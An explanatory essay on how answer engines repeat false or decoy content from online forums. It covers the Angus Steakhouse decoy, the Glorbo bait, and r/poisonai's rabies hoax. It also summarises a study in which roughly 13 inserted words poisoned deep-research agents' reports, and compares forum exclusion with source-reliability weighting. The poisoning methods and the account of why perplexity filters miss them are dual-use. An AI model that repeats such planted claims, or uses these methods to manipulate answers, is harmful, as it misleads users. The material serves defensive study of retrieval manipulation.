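# How answer engines should handle communities that strategically mislead outsiders

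## Why some online communities mislead outsiders, and how answer engines repeat them

An answer engine is a system that searches the web for a user's question and writes a direct answer from the pages it finds, usually with citations. Examples include ChatGPT when it searches the web, the search company DuckDuckGo's Search Assist feature, and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its ordinary search results. Much of the text these systems find is user-generated content, which any member of the public can post, such as reviews, wiki edits and comments on Reddit. Reddit hosts many thousands of forums, each with its own subject, moderators and regulars.

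Regulars on a forum mostly write for one another. They know its running jokes and share its interests, while outsiders who arrive from a search result do not. Usually this does no harm, and the outsider leaves with a decent tip about a boiler or a bus route. But sometimes insiders want outsiders to believe something false, and the forum develops a motivated consensus, which is agreement that comes from a shared interest in having people believe a claim, whether or not it is true. A person who reads the thread from the start may notice this, but an answer engine restates a few lines in plain, confident prose, and its user may never see the thread.

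### From a question to an answer

Answer engines use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software retrieves text and a language model writes an answer from it. Designs differ between companies, but one example can show the usual steps. Suppose a visitor to London types "Where can I get a good steak near Leicester Square tonight?"

A language model first rewrites the question as one or more searches, because people's questions often make poor search terms. It might produce "best steakhouse Leicester Square" and "best steak sandwich central London". The visitor wanted a good steak, but the system is now looking for pages that contain the word "best".

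A search index then returns a batch of pages for each query: restaurant guides, booking sites, newspaper reviews, a Reddit thread or two. The software cuts them into passages, or takes the short snippets that the search engine supplies, and scores each one for how closely it fits the query. In a common version of this step, a model turns the query and each passage into lists of numbers, the vectors q and p, in such a way that texts on the same subject point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

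cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

A score near 1 means that the two texts are about the same thing. The formula does not account for whether the passage is true. A one-line comment that some place does the best steak sandwich in London will score very well against the second query above. A careful review of a Soho restaurant may well score worse if it mostly discusses the ageing of beef and never uses the word "best".

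The software puts the few top-scoring passages into the language model's prompt, along with the visitor's question. The model writes a few sentences, and the system adds links to the pages they came from, or seem to have come from. DuckDuckGo's help pages describe Search Assist in similar terms, with relevance as the only test for content. It scans the web for relevant content, generates a brief answer, and links to one or two sources.

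Search engines do account for reliability indirectly, by weighing a site's standing, for instance by counting links from other sites. But that standing belongs largely to the site as a whole, so a joke posted on Reddit this morning can rank higher, helped by twenty years of useful posts there.

A single web page can be enough to mislead several answer engines. For the BBC's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (2026), a reporter published a page that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, cited a championship that does not exist, and put the reporter first. In less than 24 hours, Google's Gemini app, its AI Overviews and ChatGPT were all repeating the ranking when asked. No honest page on the subject existed, which made it a data void, a topic on which so little has been published that a few pages determine what searchers see. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use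 Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes research which found that just 13 words of retrieved text, on a site such as Reddit or Wikipedia, were often enough to manipulate the output.

Forum members who set out to fool AI tend to talk about its training, the long process in which a model learns from a vast body of text. Their posts can also reach answers through retrieval, which is much faster. A post can appear in an answer within hours of being written, with no change to the model, and can disappear just as fast once the page is removed or the company filters it out.

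### The steakhouse that Londoners recommended

In October 2024 a member of r/london, a Reddit forum for the city, complained about the crowds at the Black Pig, a Borough Market stall whose sandwich had become famous through TikTok and Instagram videos. According to the complaint, as reported in Gizmodo's *Redditors Are Trying to Poison Google’s AI*, more than 200 people were queueing on each of the member's last two visits, and those at the front were photographing their food and then throwing most of it away.

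Another member, Greenawayer, suggested that influencers go and be amazed by the steak sandwich at Angus Steakhouse. Londoners got the joke at once. The chain has branches all over the West End, and London Centric's *How a post on Reddit accidentally kickstarted the revival of Angus Steakhouse* explains that its name has been shorthand for a tourist trap since the 1980s. Thousands of users upvoted the comment, the Latin Times (2024) reported, and at least five more threads of rave reviews followed over a few days.

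The reviews of Angus Steakhouse got sillier over time. Cooper (2024), in *Why are Londoners ‘love-bombing’ this tourist-trap restaurant chain?*, found one from a customer who claimed to have gone in for a selfie and come out engaged, and another claiming that every branch had its own abattoir. A third reviewer claimed to remember the place as a roadside shed where the Rolling Stones and Oasis had played before they were famous. When readers reported one of the threads as spam, a mock-solemn notice said the thread would stay up "with a heavy heart", since it broke no rules and the forum could not keep its beloved steakhouse secret for ever. Coffey (2024), in *Angus Steakhouse controversy proves that we can’t sleepwalk into a world*, quotes the notice at length.

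Some members were open about their aim. One hoped AI would learn from the thread and direct tourists to the chain whenever they asked for the best place to eat in central London. This is a decoy recommendation, which is praise for a poor option given to draw outsiders away from a better one.

There is some evidence that the decoy worked on ordinary search results. Members also posted false praise on Google and Tripadvisor, including a rave review of the steak sandwich by someone who claimed to be vegetarian, and the Wall Street Journal found Angus Steakhouse among Google's first ten results for "best steakhouse in London". Carter (2024), in the public relations column *The Scoop*, relayed that finding but could not reproduce it. When PR Daily, which publishes the column, ran the same search, it found only a Reddit thread of unanimous praise. Google's results vary with place and time, so both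 reports may be right.

The early reports contain no such evidence about AI answers. In October, Gizmodo and Coffey both wrote about the plan to fool AI, but neither quotes an answer that recommended the chain. By November, London Centric had concluded that the attempt to push the restaurant up Tripadvisor and into AI recommendations had failed, though it describes no test of this. Failure would not be very surprising, because a few days of jokes had to compete with the enormous amount people have written about where to eat steak in London.

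It is unclear whether the forum's posts directly increased the chain's trade. Google searches for its name spiked, and its chief executive, Paul Sarlas, confirmed a rise in diners and announced plans to expand. Mobile electronic billboards in London repeated the forum's insincere verdict on the steak sandwich. But newspapers were already sending reviewers by then, and the extra diners may have come because of the coverage. The pictures of queues came from Reddit, as did the claims about abattoirs. A London Centric reporter who ate at the Oxford Circus branch liked the steak but saw nobody who appeared to have ordered the sandwich.

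Later reporting does not suggest a lasting boom. The chain had five branches in November 2024. By April 2026 it had three, according to Cooper (2026) in *Angus Steakhouse has closed one of its iconic central London restaurants*. Cooper gives no reason for the Oxford Circus closure. In June 2026, Cooper (2026) reported in *This popular American fast-food chain is taking over* that the former Piccadilly Circus branch would become an American chicken restaurant.

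### Glorbo

Players of World of Warcraft, Blizzard's online fantasy game, had a different complaint. On 20 July 2023, a member of r/wow, the game's Reddit forum, posted screenshots of articles on the gaming site Z League that closely followed the forum's threads. The member guessed that the site was using AI to scrape them. Later that day, Z League published an article based on the thread that made this accusation. Know Your Meme's *Glorbo AI Bait* describes the sequence of events.

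A member called kaefer_kriegerin then set a trap by posting an excited welcome for Glorbo, a new feature that did not exist. The post was full of claims any player would know were false, such as that the developers had been hinting at Glorbo in the card game Hearthstone since 1994, two decades before Hearthstone came out. It also revealed its purpose by wishing that "some major bot operated news websites" would write the news up. Other members added their own inventions in the comments. Film Stories' *AI-written news site tricked into publishing made-up World of Warcraft story* includes one about a quest to depose Quackion, the Aspect of Ducks.

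Within two hours, Z League published an article headlined "World of Warcraft (WoW) Players Excited for Glorbo's Introduction". The article, quoted in PC Gamer's *WoW players spring trap on hapless AI article generators*, said players were looking forward to Glorbo's effect on the game, while some worried that it would be too powerful. It also said players were divided over Klikclac, which a commenter had made up. The article was credited to Lucy Reed, whose byline Film Stories counted on more than 80 articles in a single day.

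Z League added "(Satire)" to the article's headline and changed the description beneath it, which Engadget's *Redditors troll an AI content farm into covering a fake 'WoW' feature* took as a sign of some human input. Z League then deleted the article. SlashGear's *AI Just Got Pranked Into A Mistake No Human Would've Fallen For* recounts that the site soon carried a second article, which paraphrased the comments about Glorbo. That article was also removed. From 24 July, players of another game, Destiny 2, tried the same trick with a secret boss also called Glorbo and fooled at least two more sites. It remains unknown how Z League's software worked and how much a person was involved. The company did not immediately answer TheWrap's questions, according to *Reddit Baits AI-Driven Website Into Posting Fake News*.

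Z League published articles without being asked a question, so it was not an answer engine, but its articles are the sort of page that answer engines find. The forum post had a confession in its third sentence. The article left that out and added a headline, a byline and a list of key takeaways, so anyone who later searched for Glorbo would have found a source that looked more credible and gave less reason for suspicion. In *Fooling an AI Article Writer*, Schneier (2023) expected many more such tricks, better detection by the bots, and an arms race between the two.

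### A president dead of rabies

Reddit users opened r/poisonai in January 2026 to fill AI systems with rubbish, and it had about 45,000 members by that summer. The forum advertises itself as the world's leading source of accurate and verified information. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* lists typical posts, including one claiming that American regulators had classed the vanilla soy latte as a three bean soup. The members' favourite false claim was that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies. They always wrote as if this were true, and some scolded AI models in the replies for insisting that Vance was alive.

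In June they extended the story to President Trump. *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (Gray, 2026) reproduces one post that dated his death to Sunday 7 June. In the story, Trump caught the disease from Vance, who had died at the age of 205. Also in the story, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had assured Trump that the bite would make him immortal, citing an article Kennedy had written at 14 in red crayon on a Waffle House colouring sheet.

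DuckDuckGo's Search Assist then presented the death as fact. The technology site Futurism, which broke the story, showed that a search for "when did trump die of rabies" returned a date of death, an account of the circumstances and two citations. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) dates the episode to 25 June. DuckDuckGo corrected the result and promised updates, saying that someone had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist.

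Tom's Guide names Reddit as the source of the answer, but the answer cited two other pages. One was an ABC News report about an Ohio man who really had died of rabies, and it did not mention Trump. The other was a page under the name WKNA49, which presented the story as news. Tom's Guide calls WKNA49 an official news channel, but Futurism wrote only that the page looked like the work of a local broadcaster in West Virginia, and the AI Incident Database says only that the article is false. No account confirms that a newsroom published the article, or establishes who wrote it and why.

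The wording hints at how it came about. In the passage that Tom's Guide quotes from WKNA49, unnamed sources say Kennedy had relied on "literature Kennedy produced during his youth", with no mention of the crayon or the colouring sheet. Whoever or whatever rewrote the joke kept its claims but removed the details that would have shown readers it was a joke. Z League's software had done much the same with Glorbo, and the billboards did something similar with the steak sandwich.

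A person who searches "when did trump die of rabies" has already assumed that he did, and there are few honest pages about the date of a death that never happened. The closest matches were therefore the hoax and a report of someone else's rabies. Gray reports that the false answer appeared when users asked whether the president was dead. If so, the failure is worse, because that question doesn't assume he died. There is no public information on how many people saw the answer, for how long, or after which searches.

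Compared with the steakhouse, the episode suggests that an invention spreads best when few true pages compete with it. Glorbo, the hot-dog championship and the president's rabies had almost no such competition, while there are plenty of true pages about London's restaurants. Four cases are a weak basis for a rule, but a decoy on a subject with less coverage, such as a swimming spot or a village pub, might spread much further than the steakhouse did.

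### What members want, and what they do about it

The Londoners wanted shorter queues at places that outsiders' attention had spoiled for them, and they hoped to direct that attention elsewhere. Other communities protect a resource that more users would deplete, or knowledge that gives its holders status. Fishers who keep their fishing spots secret are an old example of both. The Warcraft players and r/poisonai objected to companies turning forum posts into products without asking, and they protested by posting false information. Amusement played a part in all three cases, and it was probably enough of a motive for many who joined in.

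The simplest method is silence. If members never name a place they love, an answer engine has nothing false to repeat, but its account of the city is incomplete in a way users cannot see. A decoy does more, because it recommends something else in that place's stead. It works best when it is dull and plausible. If the Londoners had left out the abattoirs and written fifty mild recommendations, an outsider would have had very few clues to the deception. The third method, absurd invention, deliberately gives up that plausibility. Insiders enjoy it because they can see it is false, and a system with ordinary knowledge of the world could detect it too, for example from the fact that vice presidents do not live to 205.

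A decoy is also harder to refute because it may contain no false statement of fact. Whether a steak sandwich is the best in London is a matter of taste. The restaurant critic Jay Rayner told London Centric that the chain's restaurants are "not awful", but that better places charge the same. A tourist who followed the forum's advice would have had an adequate but overpriced lunch.

The cases also differ in whom the members meant to fool. The London decoy was meant to fool people, and its creators used machines to reach them. Glorbo was meant to fool a machine, and its author made that almost explicit. r/poisonai targets the companies that build AI, not the people who happen to believe its stories. Some jokes have no target outside the forum. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* traced a notorious Google answer to a comment about putting glue in pizza sauce. The comment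 was a joke among Reddit users, but a search system later showed it to people who had no way of knowing that. It would be wrong to call the joke deceit, although someone cooking gets the same advice either way. Intentions can also be mixed within a single thread. Some of the people who praised Angus Steakhouse hoped to move tourists around London, and others were only continuing the joke.

### Members and infiltrators

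In all three cases, the people who misled outsiders belonged to the forum. Infiltrators are outsiders who join a community, or pretend to have joined, to use its good name for their own purposes. Examples include commercial spam on the health forum r/Biohackers and a secret AI experiment on Reddit users by University of Zurich researchers. Neither Reddit nor the moderators knew about the experiment beforehand, and Reddit banned every account involved, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers*. When an organised or paid campaign hides behind accounts that look like independent members of the public, it is called astroturfing. Its newest form overlaps with answer-engine optimisation, the business of writing or placing content so that answer engines will repeat it. Robbie Fordyce, a media researcher at Monash University, told Gray that the same act might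 count as poisoning or as a brand campaign, depending on one's perspective.

Infiltrators tend to leave traces. Their accounts are often new or newly bought, they keep mentioning one product, and they post in patterns that real people seldom produce. Platforms have long looked for these signs. Reddit told Gray that it uses language models to find "subtle, coordinated patterns of fake behavior" and that its recent improvements block 23 million views of spam a day.

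A search for fake behaviour would find nothing among the regulars of r/london, because their accounts are real. Many of the accounts are probably years old, with a long history of sound advice on night buses, landlords and dentists. Suppose that one regular has written 1,000 comments about the city, and that six of them praise Angus Steakhouse. If all six are lies, 99.4 per cent of the comments are still honest. Some systems estimate source reliability, the probability that a source's claim is true, from the claims that can be checked. Such a system would rate this member very highly, and the rating would be right on every subject except Angus Steakhouse. It might not count the six comments against the member, since nobody can check a claim about the best sandwich.

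Timing helps only a little. Five threads in a few days about a restaurant that nobody used to recommend is unusual, but a stall that has just gone viral can honestly attract the same attention, as the Black Pig did. The better clues are in the surrounding discussion: the complaint about influencers, the commenter's hope that AI is listening, and the vegetarian's love of steak. Someone reading the whole discussion would find them within a minute or two, but a system that keeps only the passage closest to the question may discard them all.

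## The case for leaving forums out of answers

An answer engine that discards the clues that would expose a decoy could avoid the problem by not using forum posts at all. The argument for this applies even if most forum members are honest. Anyone can post on a forum, usually for free and under a made-up name, and a few words in the right place can change an answer that many people will read. Filters tend to miss false recommendations because they look much like sincere ones. An engine that cannot tell which posts are honest should therefore leave out all forum posts, or use them only on subjects where a wrong answer does little harm.

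A rough calculation shows why somebody might accept such a blunt rule. Let p be the probability that a forum passage misleads the user, H the harm it does in that case, and B the benefit of an honest passage. Leaving the passage out is the better choice when

p × H > (1 − p) × B

If one passage in a hundred misleads, leaving forums out is better when the harm from a misleading passage is more than 99 times the benefit of an honest one. Bad advice about a drug could easily exceed that ratio, while bad advice about photographing the northern lights almost certainly would not. So a person could consistently ban forum posts from answers about medicine and allow them in answers about cameras.

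Exclusion also handles the problem of insiders unusually well. Most other remedies require the engine to work out who is lying, and many would fail on the r/london regular with 994 honest comments and six false ones. An engine that never uses the forum doesn't have to judge that person.

### The glue answer and Google's response

Google opened AI Overviews to everyone in the United States in May 2024. Within days, users were sharing its advice to keep cheese from sliding off pizza by adding about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue to the sauce. According to 404 Media, the advice came from an 11-year-old Reddit joke, and Google was paying Reddit $60 million a year under a data-sharing agreement.

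Google explained its response in *AI Overviews*, a blog post announcing more than a dozen technical changes. It had limited user-generated content "in responses that could offer misleading advice", cut back on satirical content, and restricted overviews for queries where they had been less helpful. Google did not say which subjects the limit covered or how its systems recognised a response that could mislead, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the change achieved. The post also described forums as "often a great source of authentic, first-hand information".

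In March 2025 Google announced What People Suggest, a search feature that used AI to sort online discussions of health conditions into themes. Google explained in *6 health AI updates we shared at The Check Up* that people value hearing from others with similar experiences. A year later, Google had removed the feature. According to eWeek's *Google Kills AI Health Feature After Safety Backlash* (2026), critics had objected that the material came from forums and social media rather than medical professionals, though Google described the removal as a simplification unrelated to safety.

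Then, in May 2026, Google made forums more prominent in its AI responses. In *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*, Budaraju (2026), a vice president for Search, announced that these responses would include previews of public discussions and social media posts, with the name of the author or community beside the link. Budaraju's example was a photography forum's advice on exposure times for the northern lights. Engadget's *Google's AI search results will now turn to Reddit for expert advice* pointed out that the company's sample screenshot put such quotes under the heading "Expert Advice". Together, these decisions come close to the partial version of the view, in which forums are limited where bad advice could hurt someone and welcomed elsewhere.

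No one prominent seems to argue for excluding forums entirely. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) provide the best evidence for doing so in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, but even they tested a complete block without recommending one.

### How far a few words can travel

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech studied deep-research agents, which are answer engines that break a question into many searches and write a long report with citations. They used 16 questions and ten rewordings of each, 176 in all, to see whether different wordings led to the same pages. The questions covered 11 topics, including brunch in Detroit, antivirus software, cryptocurrencies and how to cancel Comcast's internet service. The team chose subjects on which community advice is useful and manipulation could be profitable, so the results do not describe web searches in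 general.

The team put these questions to three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. User-generated pages made up 17 to 23 per cent of what the agents retrieved, and more than half of those came from Reddit. The agents kept retrieving the same user-generated pages. OmniThink, for instance, retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 wordings of a question about whether a Roomba or a Dyson vacuum was better. Someone who alters a page like that can reach many users without knowing what they will type.

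To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues simulated the alteration without posting anything online. Their software intercepted each agent's search results and, whenever the agent's own searches returned a chosen page, added about 13 words to that page's result praising something that did not exist. For Mexican food near Austin, the added text praised a fictional restaurant called Sol Azteca. Co-STORM had recommended four real restaurants when the search results were unaltered, but its report from the altered results described Sol Azteca as highly recommended and cited a Reddit thread.

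For each agent and topic, the team altered only the user-generated page that the agent had retrieved most often in earlier runs. They counted a run as exposed if the agent received the altered page, then checked whether the invention appeared in the finished report.

| Agent | Runs exposed to the altered page | Share of all reports naming the invention | Share of exposed reports naming it |
|---|---|---|---|
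| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

No report named an invention without exposure, so the figures in each row fit together simply:

P(named) = P(exposed) × P(named | exposed)

For Co-STORM, 60.6 per cent of reports were exposed and 50.6 per cent of those named the invention, so about 30.7 per cent of all its reports named it. The paper's abstract gives 38 to 51 per cent as the share of generated reports that cited the inserted text, but in the detailed results those figures are the share of exposed reports that named the invention. Across all reports the range was 22 to 37 per cent, which is still a lot for one altered page per topic.

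The subject made a large difference. Among exposed Co-STORM reports, 89 per cent named the invented brunch spot but only 30 per cent named the invented cryptocurrency. No exposed STORM report named the cryptocurrency. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model treats an unknown coin as less credible than an unknown local business. Each figure is based on a small number of reports, but if the pattern holds, restaurants are among the easier subjects to manipulate, which makes it riskier to rely on an engine to detect a decoy.

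In most of these tests the agents saw only search snippets of about 25 words, because Reddit blocks the simple requests they use to fetch pages. Thirteen extra words stand out in so little text, so the team ran another test with whole Reddit threads from an archive and added a longer passage to the end of each. These passages made up less than 4 per cent of everything the agents retrieved, but 30 to 53 per cent of exposed reports still named the invention.

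A real attempt might do worse than the snippet test for several reasons. The simulation placed the added words in the snippet every time, while a real search engine chooses which part of a page to show and might never show a new comment. Moderators might delete the comment first, and the study did not measure how long such posts stay up. GPT-4o-mini is also well behind current models, which may be less likely to recommend a restaurant that appears in only one source.

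In another respect, the test was easier for the agents than r/london would be. Sol Azteca does not exist, so an engine could catch the lie by searching for an address and finding none. That check would not work for Angus Steakhouse, which has addresses, opening hours and a menu.

Medical supplements were the topic with the most at stake. Zhang and colleagues added it after their first draft appeared, when moderators of a supplements forum said that people were already trying to manipulate AI answers through their pages. The team adapted 460 questions from forums such as r/Supplements and r/Peptides, where members discuss many substances that American regulators have not approved, and ran them through Co-STORM with one inserted sentence about a compound that does not exist. The sentence reached the agent in 99 runs, and 46 reports, or 10 per cent of the total, named the compound. That rate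 is lower than for most of the earlier topics, which the team attributed to more varied questions. But a reader who acts on such a report may swallow or inject something, so the case for excluding forums looks strong here.

Running the same test on commercial agents would have meant publishing false claims on the live web, so the team counted the agents' citations instead. Gemini Deep Research, Google's agent, cited user-generated pages 623 times in 5,157 citations, or 12.1 per cent. OpenAI's Deep Research cited them three times in 748, or 0.4 per cent. OpenAI's agent may therefore come close to excluding these pages in practice, although the company's intent cannot be inferred from the count. The agent may retrieve few such pages, reject them, or use them without citing them.

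### Why the filters failed

An alternative to leaving forums out is to filter out the bad posts and keep the good ones. Zhang and colleagues tried a standard filter based on perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. Perplexity rises with the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each word in the text. Earlier attacks on retrieval systems often used computer-optimised strings of words that read like gibberish. Language models predict gibberish badly, so a filter can catch these attacks by removing text with high perplexity.

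In a comparison of 300 snippets containing inserted advertisements with 300 ordinary snippets of the same length, the altered ones had a lower average score, 3.29 against 3.51. A language model had written the insertions in smooth prose, while forum members write with slang, typing errors and half-finished sentences. A filter that removed high-scoring snippets would therefore have tended to remove what real people wrote and keep the advertisements.

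Reversing the filter would not help much. Given one altered and one ordinary snippet, the score would identify the altered one about two-thirds of the time, compared with half by chance. Two related measures did slightly worse. Even that small advantage would disappear with insiders, whose false praise contains the same slang and typos as their other posts.

The team also looked for signs of manipulation in the finished reports. They compared each altered report with the one the same agent had written on the same question without the insertion, using a similarity score where 1 is a perfect match. These pairs averaged between 0.86 and 0.89, while pairs of untouched reports on different questions within a topic averaged 0.72 to 0.80. The insertion had changed only a sentence or two, so the altered reports looked normal.

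This test was rather weak because it measured overall resemblance. A list of the names that appeared in one report but not the other would have included Sol Azteca, but also every honestly recommended restaurant that only forum members knew about, and the engine would still have had to tell them apart.

Zhang and colleagues did not test the obvious alternative of having a language model judge each passage before use. They only estimated that this would require 7 to 11 per cent more model calls if it checked user-generated pages, and 33 to 61 per cent more if it checked every page. The smaller increase seems manageable. Accuracy is the harder problem. The team expected that a purpose-built classifier would always lag behind the manipulators and would discard sincere comments that mentioned a brand. Zhang told 404 Media that moderators face a similar difficulty, since people do post about good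 restaurants and a forum can hardly forbid such posts just because a comment might mislead an AI. Methods that examine accounts or agreement between sources may do better, but these results give little support for filtering forum posts by their wording alone.

### What blocking costs

Blocking works against text inserted on the blocked sites, since an agent cannot repeat what it never retrieves. But it also removes the sites' other content. Zhang and colleagues ran all 176 questions through Co-STORM again with eight platforms blocked: Reddit, YouTube, Facebook, Wikipedia, Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora. The agent used about ten pages per question, down from twelve or thirteen, and did not make up for the loss with extra searches. Its reports shrank from 547 words to 514 on average.

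Another language model graded the reports from 1 to 5 on coverage, novelty, relevance and depth. The average fell from 4.30 to 4.26. A separate measure of how much the sources differed from one another fell from 0.604 to 0.585. On these numbers, exclusion seems to do almost no harm, although the abstract says that blocking "degrades the quality" of reports. Readers would hardly notice a drop of 0.04 on a five-point scale.

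The paper gives a good reason not to believe that. The grades mostly reflect how well the underlying model writes, and depend very little on which sources it used. A report on brunch in Detroit can be relevant, broad and well organised without containing anything a regular customer would know. None of the four criteria measures whether the brunch is good. The average also includes questions that nobody needs a forum to answer, such as Amazon's customer service phone number, which makes the loss look smaller. A fair test would send people to the restaurants, or at least ask Detroit residents to mark the lists.

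The block was also both too wide and too narrow. It removed Wikipedia, which few people would call a forum and where other editors can correct a false claim, but left many sites where the public can post. Some of the study's sample reports on cancelling Comcast's Xfinity service cite the company's own customer forum, which is not among the eight platforms. To leave out all forums, an engine would have to recognise thousands of them, as well as the comment sections under ordinary articles.

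Using forums only for harmless subjects loses fewer useful answers than excluding them entirely, but it does little about decoys. Where to eat lunch is a harmless subject, so this rule would keep out the advice about glue and let in the praise of Angus Steakhouse. Communities often guard pleasant, scarce things such as swimming spots and village pubs, and the rule would allow forum posts about most of these too. A defender can fairly answer that the honest tips are worth the risk of an overpriced steak. That may be right, but the defender then concedes that exclusion does little in the case most like ordinary local secrecy.

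### Other sites are open too

A more serious problem with leaving forums out is that other sites also publish unchecked text. Thomas Germain, the reporter whose hot-dog ranking fooled Google and ChatGPT, had published it on a personal website with little traffic. Germain told Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that companies use the same tactic. Germain pointed to a study which found that, for searches about the best product of some kind, ChatGPT cited a company blog post ranking the company's own product first in about 44 per cent of cases. Germain also found health answers that relied on a fake study a company had put online. If an engine drops Reddit from a question about antivirus software, sellers' pages will make up a larger share of the remaining sources.

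False claims also move from forums to other sites. DuckDuckGo's answer about the president's rabies cited two sources, neither of them on Reddit, so blocking Reddit would have left both in place. The glue claim also spread beyond forums. Roytburg (2024), in *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back*, relayed a report by The Verge that Google was again telling people how much glue to put on pizza, this time citing a Business Insider article about the original mistake. When Roytburg's colleagues at Fortune tried similar searches, no overview appeared, so Google may have fixed the problem by then. Another answer from that spring, which recommended eating rocks, did not come from a forum at all. Google said it came from satire that a geological software company had republished on its website.

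A stricter engine might admit only sources with some institutional standing, but Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, has shown that these can fail too. She invented an eye condition, bixonimania, and described it in blog posts and preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. According to Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she credited the preprints to a university that does not exist, thanked colleagues aboard the Starship Enterprise, and stated that the whole paper was made up. In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot nevertheless called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*, and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. A paper in a peer-reviewed journal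 then cited it as an emerging condition. The chatbots may have picked it up in training or by searching, but a ban on forums would not have excluded the preprints or the journal.

Supporters of exclusion can reasonably reply that a rule can be worth having even if it closes only one route. A comment on Reddit takes a minute to write and benefits from the site's high search ranking. A new website has to earn that ranking, and it often fails. A Business Insider reporter who published a rival hot-dog ranking could not displace Germain's, which by then had support from the BBC's article and several blog posts. Germain's page had succeeded on a subject that nobody else had written about, whereas a seller of antivirus software must compete with thousands of pages. Leaving forums out would therefore make manipulation slower and harder on crowded subjects. It would do much less on obscure subjects,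 where a single page can decide the answer, and it might exclude the only people who know the truth.

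## The case for weighting sources by their record and independence

An engine that excludes forums loses honest contributors along with dishonest ones, and many retrieval researchers think it can avoid that loss. They would keep every source, estimate how often each one is right, and give more weight to the more accurate ones. A forum with a good record would carry a lot of weight and a week-old spam account almost none. Nobody would have to decide in advance whether Reddit is reputable. Researchers call this task truth discovery: working out which claims are true and which sources are reliable at the same time, using little more than the pattern of agreement between sources.

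### Scoring sources without an answer key

An answer engine could score each source's accuracy if it had the right answers to a few hundred questions, but it usually doesn't. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses the same problem in patient records, which contain errors even when nobody knows the patient's true response. Its statistical method estimates each observer's error rates without needing the true responses.

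Most later methods run a similar loop. The software first treats all sources as equally good and takes the most common answer to each question as true. It then scores each source by how often it gave those answers, and counts the votes again with more weight on the high scorers. This may change some of the answers and therefore the scores, so the software repeats the process until the results settle. The method works when sources make their mistakes independently, because careful sources then agree most of the time, while the errors of careless ones are scattered.

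For a yes-or-no question, there is an exact rule for how much more a good source should count. Suppose a source is right with probability p and answers yes. It would give that answer with probability p if yes were true, and 1 − p if it were false, so the answer multiplies the odds on yes by p/(1 − p). Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so each source gets a vote of

w = log(p / (1 − p))

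and the votes add up, as long as the sources err independently. A source that is right half the time gets a vote of zero. In natural logarithms, a source that is right 80 per cent of the time gets 1.39, and one that is right 95 per cent of the time gets 2.94. The better source therefore outvotes two of the weaker ones, but not three. A source that is right only 20 per cent of the time gets −1.39, so its yes is evidence for no.

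### Reliability-Aware RAG

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) applied the loop to retrieval. Its system, Reliability-Aware RAG, searches each source's documents separately. A source can be as broad as a news website or as narrow as one social media account.

The system cross-checks its sources before any user asks a question. It starts from test questions based on claims in the documents, such as "What causes COVID-19?" For each question, it searches one source at a time, and a language model is supposed to answer from that source's documents alone or reply that it doesn't know. Models often answer from memory instead, which can credit a source with information it doesn't contain. In one test, a small Llama model that received irrelevant documents still gave the right answer 26 per cent of the time. A filter that rejects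 answers the documents do not support cut this to 4 per cent.

Other software groups answers that mean the same thing, and then the loop begins. A source's score, s, is the share of its answers that match the current winners, excluding questions it could not answer. With N sources, its vote is N × s − 1. This simpler substitute for the logarithm also gives no vote to a source that does only as well as picking one of N answers at random. With nine sources, a score of 90 per cent gives a vote of 7.1, and a score of 10 per cent gives −0.1.

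When a user asks a question, the system checks sources from most to least reliable until it has four relevant answers, then takes a weighted majority vote. With 1,000 sources, stopping at four answers cut the text processed by 99 per cent, while accuracy fell only from 78.0 to 76.8 per cent.

Hwang and colleagues tested the system on artificial sources built from three sets of factual questions, using 200 questions from each set to estimate reliability and 1,400 to test the answers. In the harshest test there were nine sources, each with documents on about 60 per cent of the questions. Honest sources were right 90 per cent of the time and adversaries 10 per cent. On one question set, a small Llama model produced these shares of correct answers:

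| Method | 1 adversary | 5 adversaries | 7 adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability-Aware RAG | 73.7% | 67.2% | 55.8% |
| Unweighted majority vote | 74.0% | 55.7% | 32.7% |
| Ordinary RAG | 61.2% | 40.9% | 29.4% |

With seven adversaries and two honest sources, the system did as well as a version that knew every source's true reliability. It could identify the honest pair because the adversaries did not cooperate. The team wrote nine false answers to each question, and each adversary drew one at random, so two adversaries agreed only one time in nine, while the honest sources always gave the same answer. A forum with a shared motive would settle on one false answer and repeat it. If the seven adversaries had done that, they would usually have won the first round, earned the best scores and outvoted the honest pair from then on.

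The team also tested the method on real sources, comparing its estimates with fact-checkers' findings. It put one politician's reliability at 17.5 per cent, when 16.5 per cent of the collected claims were true. For a second politician the figures were 53.9 and 60.6 per cent, and for a breaking-news account on X they were 66.0 and 73.8 per cent. These are good estimates, but many news sites had covered these public claims. Hwang and colleagues warn that there are few references to cross-check on specialised topics, and there are likely to be even fewer for a local secret.

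Some later systems use reliability more simply. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies each passage's similarity score by a prior rating of its source. A close match scoring 0.9 from a source rated 0.5 would rank below a looser match scoring 0.6 from a source rated 0.9.

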